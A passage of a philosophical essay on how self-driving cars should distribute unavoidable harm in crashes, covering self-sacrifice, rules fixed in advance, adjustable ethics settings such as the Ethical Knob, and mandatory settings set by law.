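David Weinberger drew the opposite conclusion from the same admiration in Digital Trends' *Should your self-driving car kill you to save a school bus*. He imagined a future highway where all cars are autonomous and share information. The cars calculate that they can save a busload of children only by sacrificing one passenger, so that passenger's car accelerates into an abutment. "Your car murdered you," Weinberger wrote. "As it should have." He observed that people admire soldiers who throw themselves on grenades, teachers who step in front of gunmen and medical staff who travel to Ebola outbreaks, but wonder whether they could do the same. He argued that networked cars could overcome the weaknesses in human moral decisions because they would have more information than any human driver and fear would not stop them.

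Weinberger and the commenter both accept that the pilot's act is right and that fear stops many people from doing the same. If so, a machine that does it every time is an improvement. The commenter cannot easily reply that the machine would be acting wrongly, because he has already said that its action would be right apart from the loss of autonomy.

A better reply is that Weinberger has not shown there is a weakness to overcome. A soldier who stays in his trench while another man covers the grenade has not failed in any duty. If dying for the children is also beyond the passenger's duty, the car that kills him takes away his permission to live rather than correcting a moral failing.

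It then matters why people may decline to sacrifice themselves. Some philosophers think that heroism would be everyone's duty if human beings were not so frail, and that we excuse them for this frailty. This would support Weinberger, since software feels no fear that would need excusing. John Rawls wrote instead that supererogatory acts would normally be duties if it were not for the loss or risk to the person who performs them. A passenger loses his life whether a frightened driver or a machine steers into the wall, so on Rawls's account it makes no difference that the machine feels no fear. Rawls's explanation is more convincing here, because few people would say that a fearless soldier has a duty to fall on a grenade. Heyd also describes a stronger view, on which the freedom to go beyond duty is valuable in itself. On that view, Weinberger's highway would lack something good even if every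 passenger would have agreed to die.

None of this rules out imposing smaller risks. The University of Colorado's *The Ethics of Driverless Cars*, a set of course notes, suggests regulators could set a "moral floor", a minimum that every car must do for others. A person may have to rescue a drowning child if nobody else is around, but does not have to give all her savings to charity. By the same reasoning, a car might have to risk its passenger's wrist, but not his neck, to save a pedestrian's life. The notes don't specify how much sacrifice the floor should require.

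Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, whose research prompted the blog post, found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) that people praised cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save many others, but preferred a car that would protect them. This could be selfishness, or it could be that they regard such a sacrifice as admirable but not as a duty.

### Passengers who know the risk

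The passenger might know what the car would do. Philosophy Talk's *Driverless Cars at the Moral Crossroads* (2017) imagined fine print warning that the car may decide, on moral grounds, to harm its passenger in an emergency. It also pointed out that a taxi driver has an instinct for self-preservation, whatever he feels about his passenger, while a car need not have one. Someone who reads the warning and gets in anyway has made an informed choice, if he had another way to travel.

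A passenger whose car might sacrifice him to save pedestrians does not usually deserve the admiration that people feel for the pilot. He accepts a very small risk in return for a convenient journey, and he is probably thinking about where he is going rather than strangers. He deserves more credit if he could have taken a car that always protected its occupants but chose this one for the sake of pedestrians.

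In *Self Sacrifice Devices and Self Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), John Danaher imagined a purer case, in which a person could carry a small device that signals to nearby self-driving cars that she is willing to die in an unavoidable crash. Danaher compared it to an organ donor card, although the device would take effect while its carrier was still alive. He thought it would let people exercise an extreme form of virtue and act on a preference that many report. But he worried that committing in advance might undermine the sacrifice, which is good partly because it is unforced and often spontaneous.

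Planning a sacrifice in advance does not seem to make it less admirable. Someone who volunteers for a dangerous medical experiment may have thought about it for weeks, and Heyd considers volunteering one of the clearest examples of a supererogatory act. He also argues that if making a promise goes beyond duty, so does keeping it, even though the promise is binding once made. The wearer's generosity likewise lies in putting the device on. She still differs from the pilot, who has to master his fear when the danger is in front of him, because she has nothing left to do when her moment comes.

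Danaher's worry about social pressure is more serious. Western societies have traditionally expected men to die for women and children, so men might wear the device only because others expected it. He also feared that governments would force people to wear devices that ranked them by social worth. He concluded that the arguments against the idea were stronger than those for it.

### Outcome, character and choice

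Admiration for the pilot mixes the good outcome, the character he showed and his freedom to do otherwise. These do not always occur together. Ballard showed courage even though the grenade would have harmed nobody. A car that hits the wall saves ten people without anyone being brave. A pilot who considers staying but ejects was free to choose, even if his aircraft destroys the houses.

Letting software decide need not make the outcome worse, and could make it better if the software reacts faster and more reliably than a person. It does remove a chance to show character. But a woman who would have driven over a cliff to spare some children has the same character when she is a passenger in a robotaxi, and she can be generous in other ways.

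Delegation does remove the choice from someone who would otherwise have been driving, and how much he loses depends on what he would have done. If the car never leaves the road, it will kill children he would have died to save, and he has to live with that. If the car goes over the cliff and he would have done the same, the outcome is what he wanted, although the sacrifice is no longer his. If he would have stayed on the road, perhaps because he has young children or is afraid, the car takes his life when he may have had no duty to give it. People who would have refused the sacrifice lose the most when it is imposed, although critics who invoke the pilot have heroes in mind.

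## The case for delegation from predictability and consistency

Defenders of delegation are thinking of an ordinary person rather than a hero, perhaps a tired driver who looks up and sees children in the road. People do worst when a crash is imminent, because they panic and have more information than they can process. Yet this is when many want to be able to override the computer, according to Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver*. Defenders therefore argue that people should make important decisions before an emergency when they can.

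### Consistency and predictability

A vehicle is consistent if it responds in the same way whenever the relevant facts are the same, whoever is on board or in the road. It is predictable if others can foresee what it will do. The two words often appear together, but a driver or a car can have either quality without the other.

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, reported that most collisions in trials of driverless vehicles up to then had happened when the vehicle stopped unexpectedly, for example at an amber light or a congested junction. A car that stops at every amber light is consistent, but a driver behind who expects it to go through cannot predict what it will do. Conversely, a man who always stops for his neighbours at the village crossing and never for strangers is predictable to everyone in the village, but he is inconsistent because he treats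 like cases differently.

### Four arguments for a rule fixed in advance

One advantage of a rule is that people can consider it calmly in advance. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) discusses what a car should do when an animal appears in front of it. The answer depends on whether there is time to brake, whether a lorry is following too closely, and whether the animal is a squirrel, which the car could safely run over, or a deer, which could injure the people inside. Swerving one way may lead into a ditch and the other way into oncoming traffic, and it matters how many people are in each car. A driver has a second or two to weigh all this, but engineers can spend months on these questions, consult other people, and give the car what Lin calls a "thoughtful decision-making script".

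A startled driver may react without deciding anything. Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* describes a driver who flinches away from a large truck before noticing the cyclists on his other side. Another driver might swerve to protect the cyclists without realising he is in danger himself. Neither reaction is much of a moral decision, so it seems odd to prefer either on moral grounds to a considered rule.

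A rule can also treat people equally. A child's chance of surviving should not depend on whether the driver slept badly, has just had an argument, or cares less about children who look different from his own. Software has no moods, and engineers can leave a person's race or apparent wealth out of its calculations, which they can't do with a driver's judgment.

But a consistent rule can still be unfair if it is based on the wrong facts. Goodall cites crash data showing that in comparable collisions a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. If a car had to hit one of two vehicles and was programmed to minimise expected deaths, it would tend to hit the one driven by a young man. It would also hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which punishes the rider who took more care. Many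 people would call this discrimination even though every car would make the same choice.

Other road users can plan around a car whose behaviour they can predict. This works best between machines. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to exchange information constantly, so that a line of them could brake at the same moment and safely drive closer together. People find a driverless car harder to read because it lacks the cues they get from human drivers, such as a nod, a wave, or visible distraction by a ringing phone or a crying child. Its makers would have to find other ways to tell people what it is about to do.

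Finally, engineers can inspect a rule, test it, and correct it in every vehicle at once. Cars that run the same software effectively have the same driver, as Sparrow and Howard put it. Driving instructors have to teach one person at a time, and no examiner can find out how a learner would react on the hillside. Times Higher Education mentions simulations showing that early attempts to program cars to minimise damage would have led a car to hit a child to avoid a large box. Engineers who find such a fault in a simulation can remove it before anyone is hurt.

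This argument is weaker for cars that learn to drive from examples. Goodall warned that people cannot understand how a neural network reaches a decision, and that engineers who do not know why a car misbehaved cannot be sure of preventing it from happening again. A manufacturer could train a network to favour its own customers, and outsiders might discover this only from years of crash statistics. He therefore wanted manufacturers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to agree on open rules limiting what a trained network could do. Researchers can still test a network without understanding how it works, but only in situations that somebody has thought of.

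### A hundred drivers and a hundred cars

Suppose a hundred drivers come round the bend on the hillside, one after another, and each meets three children in the road. Fifty brake promptly and stay on the road, which leaves each child with a 0.2 risk of death. Thirty-five freeze and brake late, which raises the risk to 0.6. The other fifteen steer over the cliff, and each of these drivers has a 0.9 risk of death. These numbers are invented, and in this example drivers who stay on the road are unhurt.

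On average, the drivers who brake promptly kill 30 children (50 × 3 × 0.2), those who brake late kill 63 (35 × 3 × 0.6), and 13.5 of those who go over the cliff die. If a hundred identical cars, each carrying one passenger, replaced these drivers, the result would depend on the rule the cars follow and how well they carry it out.

| Who or what is driving | Children expected to die | Drivers or passengers expected to die | Total |
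|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred human drivers | 93 | 13.5 | 106.5 |
| A hundred cars that brake promptly and stay on the road | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A hundred cars that go over the cliff | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| A hundred cars that brake late and stay on the road | 180 | 0 | 180 |

The cars that brake promptly do best here, but they would do equally well if they were all different and still braked in time. The cars that brake late are just as consistent and kill three times as many children. Consistency does add fairness between one group of children and the next. With human drivers, a child's risk is 0, 0.2 or 0.6 depending on who comes round the bend, while with the cars that brake promptly it is 0.2 for every child.

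The comparison also shows two kinds of predictability, that of drivers as a group and that of a single driver. An insurer who has watched enough drivers can forecast that about fifteen in a hundred will go over the cliff, but the children need to know what the driver in front of them will do. They can know this if every car brakes and stays on the road.

Identical cars may still behave differently if their rule depends on fine estimates. Cars that minimise expected deaths, as in the earlier sum, would go over the cliff once they estimated each child's risk at more than 0.3. If the true risk is close to that figure, a little glare on a camera could send one car over the edge while the next stays on the road. All hundred cars follow the same rule, but neither the passengers nor the children could predict what any of them would do. "Brake and never leave the road" is much easier to predict,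 but more people will sometimes die as a result, so someone who values both predictability and the best outcome in each case will have to trade one against the other.

### Premeditation

Lin himself raises a serious objection to deciding in advance. He imagines a car waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit the car from behind, which would give its passenger a minor injury such as whiplash. The engineers have programmed the car to avoid a crash if it safely can, so it turns right. The truck continues through the junction and kills a couple of the children.

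A driver might do the same in a panic, and people would probably forgive him. Lin thinks the programmer is less forgivable, because she wrote the rule a year or more earlier and far from the scene. If she knew the rule could have this result, writing it might count as premeditated homicide, and if she did not, as gross negligence.

"Homicide" seems too strong a word for what she did. She wanted to protect people from rear-end collisions, and in most cases the rule would do that harmlessly. Governments also make decisions in advance that they know will lead to deaths. A lower speed limit would prevent some deaths, but nobody accuses the transport minister of planning them. This defence is less convincing when the rule singles out a kind of victim. A programmer who tells the car to hit motorcyclists with helmets rather than those without has done more than accept a general risk, and Lin compares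 such a rule to a targeting algorithm.

Drivers are sometimes blamed for split-second decisions. In March 2015, a bus driver on the Franschhoek Pass in South Africa swerved to avoid two cyclists on a sharp corner. The bus overturned, killing three passengers. According to Science Focus, the police talked of prosecuting him for culpable homicide, which in South African law means negligent killing.

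Lin is right that engineers cannot excuse their decisions as instinct, but that does not make a driver's instinct better. Lin himself concludes that people with time to think have a responsibility to make better decisions than drivers who react by reflex. If engineers do so, fewer children will be hit, and when a child is hit, someone can be asked to justify the rule. Engineers may dislike having to justify it, but everyone else is better off than with a driver who cannot remember why he swerved.

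The objection is stronger when the rule kills a passenger who did not know about it. Lin describes a car that drives off a cliff to spare a school bus, and calls such a sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not". He wants manufacturers to explain to their customers and the public beforehand how their cars will behave. This would also make the cars more predictable, since people cannot plan around a secret rule.

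### One mistake, many crashes

A bad rule endangers more people than a bad driver does, because many cars follow it. In the example above, a hundred human drivers make different mistakes and some make none, whereas a hundred cars that brake late all fail in the same way. If the engineers had not run the simulation with the child and the box, every car they sold might have had this fault.

Defenders reply that engineers can also correct the fault everywhere, while each new generation of human drivers repeats the same mistakes. This is a good reply if someone notices the fault quickly, but a weaker one for a rule that matters only in rare emergencies, because there may be few crashes to learn from and each may look like bad luck.

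Using several kinds of software would limit the damage from any one mistake. But then a child's chances would depend on which company made the car, and some of the consistency would be lost.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin defended autonomous weapons on the grounds that they might follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers, who often break them. As Schieman explains in an article on robotic weapons, Arkin concluded that the machines need only improve on human conduct, not be perfect. The same reasoning applies to self-driving cars, provided that the comparison counts both the everyday mistakes they avoid and the rare mistake that every car makes at once.

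### Exploiting a car that yields

If people know that a car will always give way, some will take advantage. Lin expects drivers to cut in front of driverless cars because the cars will slow down or swerve. Sparrow and Howard add that pedestrians may learn to step out whenever they like. Banning human drivers would not stop pedestrians from doing this, and it is hard to see how a society could justify deciding that people who cross in the wrong place should expect to be hit.

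People now wait at the kerb partly because they are unsure whether the driver has seen them or will stop. This unpredictability protects drivers from being exploited, but it also gets people killed. Losing that protection would mostly make passengers' journeys slower, which seems acceptable if fewer people die. Cities could deal with the worst cases as they deal with other obstruction of traffic.

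The drawbacks of predictability would be much greater if cars were known to sacrifice their passengers. Three people who wanted to kill someone could stand in the road on the hillside and wait for her car to drive off the cliff. Teenagers testing a rumour about what the car would do could kill her without intending any harm. A rule that keeps the car on the road and makes it brake as hard as it can is much harder to exploit in this way. Anyone who wants the advantages of predictability therefore has a reason to prefer rules that give strangers little power over the passenger.

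### Acting for moral reasons

Even if the cars did better than people in all these respects, their consistency might have no moral merit. One argument for this view began in the debate about autonomous weapons. Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser were dissatisfied with the existing objections to such weapons, because most of the objections concerned faults that engineers might one day fix, and most would also have ruled out driverless cars.

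Their own objection was that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They imagined a sociopathic soldier in a just war who obeys his orders, spares civilians and uses no more force than he should, but does not care about the suffering of the people he kills. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the passage at length. They argued that if it is wrong to send such a man to war, it is also wrong to send a machine, because neither acts for moral reasons. They accepted that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh this objection.

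Dombrovszki argues that this objection to autonomous weapons also applies to self-driving cars, since they sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions. He thinks this shows that people are prejudiced against the weapons, though it could equally show that they have been too relaxed about the cars. But the cases differ. A soldier's job is to kill, so it matters a great deal whether he recognises any reason not to, whereas a car has to choose between lives only when something has gone badly wrong. We also ask less of drivers than of soldiers. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only because he fears a fine may not deserve much praise, but pedestrians are as safe as they would be if he did it out of concern for them.

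Robert Sparrow's objection in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) goes further. He describes a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in reduced health. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on the work of professional ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night. Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow, although nobody would object if Adam had used an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. He argues that anyone competent can do a sum for someone else, but the person who faces a moral dilemma has to resolve it himself. Any remorse Adam later feels will be about his own decision, not the app's.

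Sparrow, drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, concludes that a machine cannot face a moral dilemma, because nothing is at stake for it in what it decides. It has no life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change. He also holds that two people in the same outward circumstances may face different dilemmas, since their characters and histories are part of the situation. This challenges the idea of consistency itself, because a hundred cars on the hillside may be treating a hundred different cases as if they were the same.

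This is a fair point about the driver, but not about the children, whose claim to protection does not depend on the driver's life story. Treating the cases alike seems right when the choice is about the children's safety. But the driver's history may well matter to whether he should give up his own life, and a uniform rule has to ignore it.

Sparrow's account also suggests that the moral merit the car lacks may belong to people. He says that a machine's designers, or perhaps its users, do the ethics and remain responsible for the consequences. Sparrow and his colleagues note in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that most discussions of AI ethics similarly assume that human beings are always ultimately responsible for a machine's "decisions". If engineers write a rule because they care about the children, they have acted for a moral reason, and the car carries out their rule. Calling the car fair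 then only means that its makers were fair. If they wrote the rule to reduce the company's legal bills, nobody has acted well, although the children may still be safer than with a human driver.

### When human driving becomes hard to defend

Sparrow and Howard argue that people may eventually have a duty to let machines drive. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to endanger others who have not agreed to it. This is why most people support laws against drink-driving. If driverless vehicles become safer for third parties than human drivers, anyone who still chooses to drive will expose others to an easily avoidable risk. Sparrow and Howard call such a driver "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot" and think human driving should then be illegal. They also think it is unethical to sell driverless vehicles until they are safer than human drivers.

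Sparrow and Howard also expect the courts to discourage manual driving. Someone injured by a human driver could sue him for negligence because he had switched off a system less likely to crash. Victims could also sue manufacturers for selling cars that still let people drive. Sparrow and Howard doubt that governments could ban all manual driving at once, since people keep their cars for about ten years and some love driving them. They think the law would more likely require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual option.

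The argument depends on what "safer" means. A small number of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Replacing all human drivers with such cars would save lives overall but put many careful people at slightly greater risk. Someone who judges policies by their total consequences would accept this, while someone who thinks, with Kant, that we owe something to each individual might wait until the cars were safer than most drivers, or even than the best. Sparrow and Howard take the first view on questions of public health, and expect engineers to close the gap quickly in any case.

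It is harder to say how much extra risk a society may tolerate for the sake of freedom. Sparrow and Howard admit that it already tolerates a good deal, since it could lower speed limits but does not. Their comparison with drink-driving is strongest if machines are much safer than human drivers, because it would be strange to treat a sober, careful driver like a drunk one if he were only very slightly more dangerous than the machine.

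If the difference is large, though, their argument is a serious problem for the critic who wants to keep the driver's power to sacrifice himself. The hillside emergency lasts a few seconds, and most drivers will never face one. To be sure of having the choice, a driver would have to drive the car himself every day, and other people, including children crossing the road, would bear the added risk on every ordinary journey. He could avoid this only if the car did the everyday driving and gave the decision back to him in time.

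## Letting the owner choose in advance

A driver could also keep the decision by making it before he sets out. With a personal ethics setting, the owner or passenger chooses the rule for distributing unavoidable harm. The car still handles everyday driving, so children crossing the road benefit from any safety advantage the software has over a person. In an emergency, the car applies the chosen rule at a machine's speed.

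### When a designer has to ask

Millar, who thinks of a car as a moral proxy for its user, wanted designers to offer such options where they reasonably could. He argued in Quartz that the tunnel case, in which the car must hit a child or kill its passenger, has no correct answer, and that it would be arbitrary either to always hit the child or to always sacrifice the passenger.

He thought engineers could make some decisions without consulting people. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, he described a nurse in intensive care. Once a patient has agreed to a course of treatment, the nurse can choose among many drugs and needs new consent only if the treatment changes. A car could likewise choose its lane and following distance, but it would need the passenger's instructions for the tunnel.

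Millar also gives the example of Mia, an alcoholic with a broken pelvis whose rented care robot refuses to bring her any more alcohol. He thinks how much she drinks in her own home is up to her. But her drinking mainly harms herself, whereas the passenger's choice in the tunnel could kill a child. Millar also suggests designers consider all the "moral users" of a device, meaning everyone whose moral situation it affects. The child is a moral user of the car too under that definition, and a setting that only the passenger controls gives her no say.

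### The Ethical Knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) described how such a control might work and how the law might treat it. Their knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers if that will save other people. In impartial mode, the car counts every life equally and minimises deaths, using a default or a random choice to settle ties. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. The user can turn the knob as circumstances change, for example when she has a child on board.

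The setting has no effect if the passenger is in no danger. When the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues want it to hit the passer-by, whatever the passenger prefers.

Three positions are enough only if the car knows who will die. Since it usually has to work with probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. Its position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the passenger's life, and the weight of another person's life is 1 − x. For each manoeuvre, the car calculates

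expected disutility = weight of the life at risk × probability of death

and chooses the manoeuvre with the smaller result. Suppose that swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and that going straight will probably kill someone else. With x at 0.6, the passenger counts her own life as worth one and a half times the other person's.

| Weights (passenger, other person) | Other person's risk if the car goes straight | Swerving | Going straight | What the car does |
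|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |

In the first row, the car puts the passenger at risk even though she favoured herself. In the second, her preference changes the outcome, since equal weights would have made the car swerve. If several people are at risk, the car multiplies the figure for each option by the number of people that option endangers. With four passengers and two people in the road, the first row becomes 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for going straight, so the car goes straight.

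It is hard for an owner to know in advance what a given setting will mean. On the hillside, going over the cliff has a 0.9 chance of killing the passenger. Suppose each of the three children has a 0.2 risk of death if the car brakes and stays on the road. The car then leaves the road only if x is below 0.4. If each child's risk is 0.4, it leaves the road at any setting below about 0.57. An owner who chose 0.5 because she wanted to treat everyone equally would therefore live in the first case and probably die in the second. Someone who simply feels that she would die for a child has no obvious number to enter.

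### The defence of necessity

Contissa and colleagues see a legal advantage in letting the passenger choose. The defence of necessity can protect a person from punishment if he harms someone to escape a danger. Its details differ between countries, but commonly the danger must be present and threaten serious bodily harm, he must not have voluntarily caused it or been able to avoid it another way, and his response must be proportionate. Contissa and colleagues think the defence would cover a driver who stays on course and kills a pedestrian because swerving would kill the driver himself, and that it could do so even if several pedestrians died.

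A programmer is in no danger when she writes the same response into a car. Lawyers disagree about whether someone can plead necessity for harming one person to rescue a third person, and Contissa and colleagues cite Santoni de Sio's view that the law does not generally allow killing an innocent person to save others. They conclude that no legal system would accept a programmer's decision to sacrifice several pedestrians for one passenger. But if the passenger makes the choice, her own life is at stake, so the defence may apply again. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurer would probably charge more for an egoistic setting.

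A court might not agree, because the passenger is in no danger when she turns the knob in her garage. Contissa and colleagues rely on the danger she foresaw, which arises when the car acts. Yet they think that by choosing in advance she loses another excuse. A driver who stays on course to avoid hitting a passer-by can say that he only let the pedestrians ahead of him die, while someone who sets a rule beforehand has equally chosen the outcome whether or not the car swerves.

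The defence is also weaker if the owner is not in the car, because she is then in no more danger than the programmer. For example, she might choose egoistic mode and lend the car to a colleague, and the car might kill a child to save him.

Some settings would be so disproportionate that they would be hard to excuse even for a passenger. With a weight of 0.95 on the passenger's life and 0.05 on a pedestrian's, the car would go straight and certainly kill the pedestrian rather than take a 10 per cent risk of killing the passenger. If she valued her life at 99 times a stranger's, the car would kill the pedestrian to avoid even a 2 per cent risk to her. Contissa and colleagues want legislators or courts to decide how much selfishness to allow.

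### Choosing for other people

Lin called adjustable ethics settings "a terrible idea" in the title of a 2014 article. Contissa and colleagues cite the article for the point that a manufacturer would share liability if its settings allowed an illegal choice. The manufacturer cannot hand all the responsibility to the owner, because it decides which options to offer and picks the default, which applies to every owner who never changes the setting.

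Offering more settings would make matters worse. An owner might ask the car to spare the young before the old, or to prefer whichever crash would cost her least in damages. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes Lin's warning that bias is a concern whenever we judge one thing better to sacrifice than another. Personal settings would leave that judgement to millions of owners, who would not have to justify it to anyone before a crash. Lin's charge of premeditation against programmers would also apply to these owners, since someone who chose egoistic mode at home cannot say afterwards that she panicked.

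The philosopher Bracanović argues in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that a selfish setting breaks Kant's rule against using people merely as means. He compares it to a plane crash survivor on a desert island who kills and eats his sleeping companion. But the survivor needs his companion's body, while the passenger in the tunnel would be better off if the child were not there. The comparison fits a car that deliberately hits a pedestrian to cushion its own crash. Bracanović's objection that the setting is partial is stronger, because the child has as much to lose as the passenger and never agreed to count for less.

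### A prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that personal settings would make even the people who choose them less safe. As Bracanović explains their argument, some owners would start with a setting that minimises deaths, notice that selfish owners were taking advantage of them, and switch to a selfish setting themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody were selfish.

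In *Autonomous cars*, a student presentation of their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people and two cars. On average, 1.5 people die if the cars protect their own occupants, and one dies if the cars minimise deaths. These figures fit a case in which two people share a car and the third travels alone, in randomly assigned seats. The occupants of one car must die, and each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses. If both cars protect their occupants, one person dies when the shared car chooses and two die when the other car chooses, which averages 1.5. If both minimise deaths, the person travelling alone always dies.

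The same assumptions give the risk to any one of the three, here called Johanna after the driver in Gogoll and Müller's argument.

| Johanna's chance of dying | The others minimise deaths | The others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 2 in 6 | 4 in 6 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1 in 6 | 3 in 6 |

Johanna lowers her risk of dying by 1 in 6 if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever the others choose, because it saves her when she is alone and her car has the choice. But the others can reason the same way, and their selfish settings together raise her risk by 2 in 6. If all three protect themselves, each has a 3 in 6 chance of dying instead of 2 in 6. Gogoll and Müller therefore wanted the state to require a single setting that minimises harm.

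In *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, Sell (2023) cites simulations by Kumfer and Burgess that support the same conclusion. Among the ethical systems they compared, favouring the car's own occupants caused the second-highest number of deaths, and minimising total harm caused the fewest. This is weak evidence for a mandatory setting, since a rule designed to minimise harm should result in few deaths.

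The dilemma also depends on people caring mostly about their own survival. In a representative German survey, Krügel found that participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. But they were choosing manoeuvres on a screen, and people may be more generous when a car shifts a small risk than when it chooses who dies.

Higher insurance premiums for selfish settings, which Contissa and colleagues expected, might also affect which setting owners choose. Most owners will never face a dilemma, so a selfish setting is worth very little to them, and even a modest surcharge could put many off. But a wealthy owner could then pay for the right to put pedestrians at greater risk.

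Pedestrians are also a problem for the example. Johanna and the others are equally likely to be in either car, so selfish settings both help and harm each of them. But a child who always walks has no setting of her own, so owners' selfish settings only harm her. This is a simpler and more serious objection than the prisoner's dilemma.

### Who people think should decide

In June 2014, the robotics website Robohub and the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group, polled readers about the tunnel. Respondents had to imagine being the only passenger in a car that could either go straight and kill the child or swerve and kill the passenger. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64 per cent wanted the car to go straight. When asked "Who should determine how the car responds?", 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent chose lawmakers,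 and 12 per cent chose manufacturers or designers.

Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) analysed the reasons people gave for their choices. Of the reasons for choosing the passenger, 55 per cent concerned the freedom to make life-and-death decisions, and another 10 per cent concerned ownership of the car. People who chose lawmakers mostly mentioned impartiality, democratic legitimacy, or the need for standard rules that would make cars behave consistently. The few who chose manufacturers mainly trusted their expertise.

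Millar, who helped to analyse the poll, later wrote that 77 per cent had denied engineers the moral authority to decide. That figure appears to combine the 44 per cent who chose passengers and the 33 per cent who chose lawmakers. But people can prefer that someone else decide without denying that engineers have any authority, and the two groups disagreed about who should have it instead.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, with 93 men and 20 women who had chosen to take part. The poll also asked every respondent to imagine being the passenger. Fewer might have left the decision to the passenger if they had been asked to imagine being the child's parents. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* warns more generally that experiments on such dilemmas often lack real-world validity. Still, the poll shows that some people who don't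 want engineers to make the decision don't want the owner to make it either.

### Whether the choice is still the owner's

A personal setting answers much of the argument from disempowerment, because people who would otherwise have been driving can say beforehand what they want. If a woman understands altruistic mode and chooses it, and her car later goes over the cliff to spare some children, nobody else has decided that she should die for them. By Kant's standard, she may have governed herself better than a driver who panics. People make a similar choice when they write instructions for their medical care in case they become unable to speak.

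Choosing in advance does not give the owner back the judgement that a driver could make on the spot. By the time her car meets the children, she may have a baby at home and a different view of what she owes to strangers. She can change the setting before any journey, which is more than Jane could do with her defibrillator, but not in the last two seconds. This seems a fairly small loss, since most frightened drivers could not use those seconds to reconsider either.

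A bigger difficulty is making sure that the owner knows what she has chosen. Asking her to pick a number between 0 and 1 is a poor way to do that. It would be better to ask her plainly, for example, whether the car should leave the road to save several people if that would probably kill her.

The knob also gives owners more power than the critic of delegation can reasonably claim for them. Altruistic mode respects a person's authority over her own sacrifice, but egoistic mode also gives her power over other people's lives. A manufacturer could therefore have the car follow a standard rule, perhaps to brake and stay on the road, unless its owner had asked it to take greater risks with her life for the sake of others. She could not ask it to give her extra protection by endangering pedestrians. Her choice should apply only when she is alone, or when every adult in the car has agreed to it and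 there are no children on board.

Somebody else would still have to choose the standard rule, but owners could volunteer to do more than it required.

### In a hired taxi

A driverless taxi belongs to the company, and the passenger may be inside for only ten minutes. According to the blog post *Can a passenger stop a self-driving car?* (2024), Waymo's riders may not sit in the driver's seat or touch the steering wheel, but they can contact the company through the app or buttons in the car. Contacting the company helps when a taxi has stopped unexpectedly, but not in an emergency that lasts two seconds.

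A company could ask passengers about self-sacrifice when they book, but they might not be able to answer calmly. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a fictional case in which a passenger who is late for a train selects "fastest route" and keeps telling the taxi to hurry after it slows down near a school. He misses the train by three minutes and complains that the option was misleading. The engineers reply that it affects the route but not the safety margins. This seems the right place to draw the line, since the route mostly concerns him, while the safety margins also protect the schoolchildren. He is also in too much of a hurry to be choosing an ethics setting for that journey.

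A passenger could instead think through her choice in advance and save it in her account, and the taxi could load it when she got in. The company might welcome this because, on Contissa and colleagues' reasoning, she could plead necessity and the company could not. But if two strangers with opposite settings shared the ride, the taxi could not follow both, and a passenger willing to sacrifice herself has no right to make that choice for the other.

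A taxi passenger has less need of such a setting, since she would not have made the decision with a human driver either. But she can fairly ask the company to tell her the rule before she gets in, while she can still choose another way to travel.

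## One rule for everyone, set by law

Under personal settings, the safety of a child who walks to school depends on the settings other people choose for their cars. A law could protect her better. A mandatory ethics setting is a single rule for distributing unavoidable harm that the law requires in every vehicle. Gogoll and Müller proposed one to free car owners from their prisoner's dilemma. They wanted an industry standard that would bind manufacturers directly, and Bracanović quotes the rule it would contain: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

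### What people would agree to in advance

Gogoll and Müller give a contractarian defence, which justifies a rule by showing that people would agree to it. Such arguments often use the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) explains that many people consider the result fair because nobody can tailor it to suit himself. In the case of traffic, people behind the veil would choose a rule without knowing whether they will be passengers or pedestrians in a crash.

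In the earlier hillside case, with one passenger and three children, the car can either go over the cliff, which gives the passenger a 0.9 risk of death, or brake and stay on the road, which endangers only the children. Suppose a woman knows all this but not which of the four people she is, and thinks each equally likely.

| Each child's risk if the car stays | Her risk if the car goes over the cliff | Her risk if the car stays |
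|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ¼ × 0.9 = 0.225 | ¾ × 0.2 = 0.15 |
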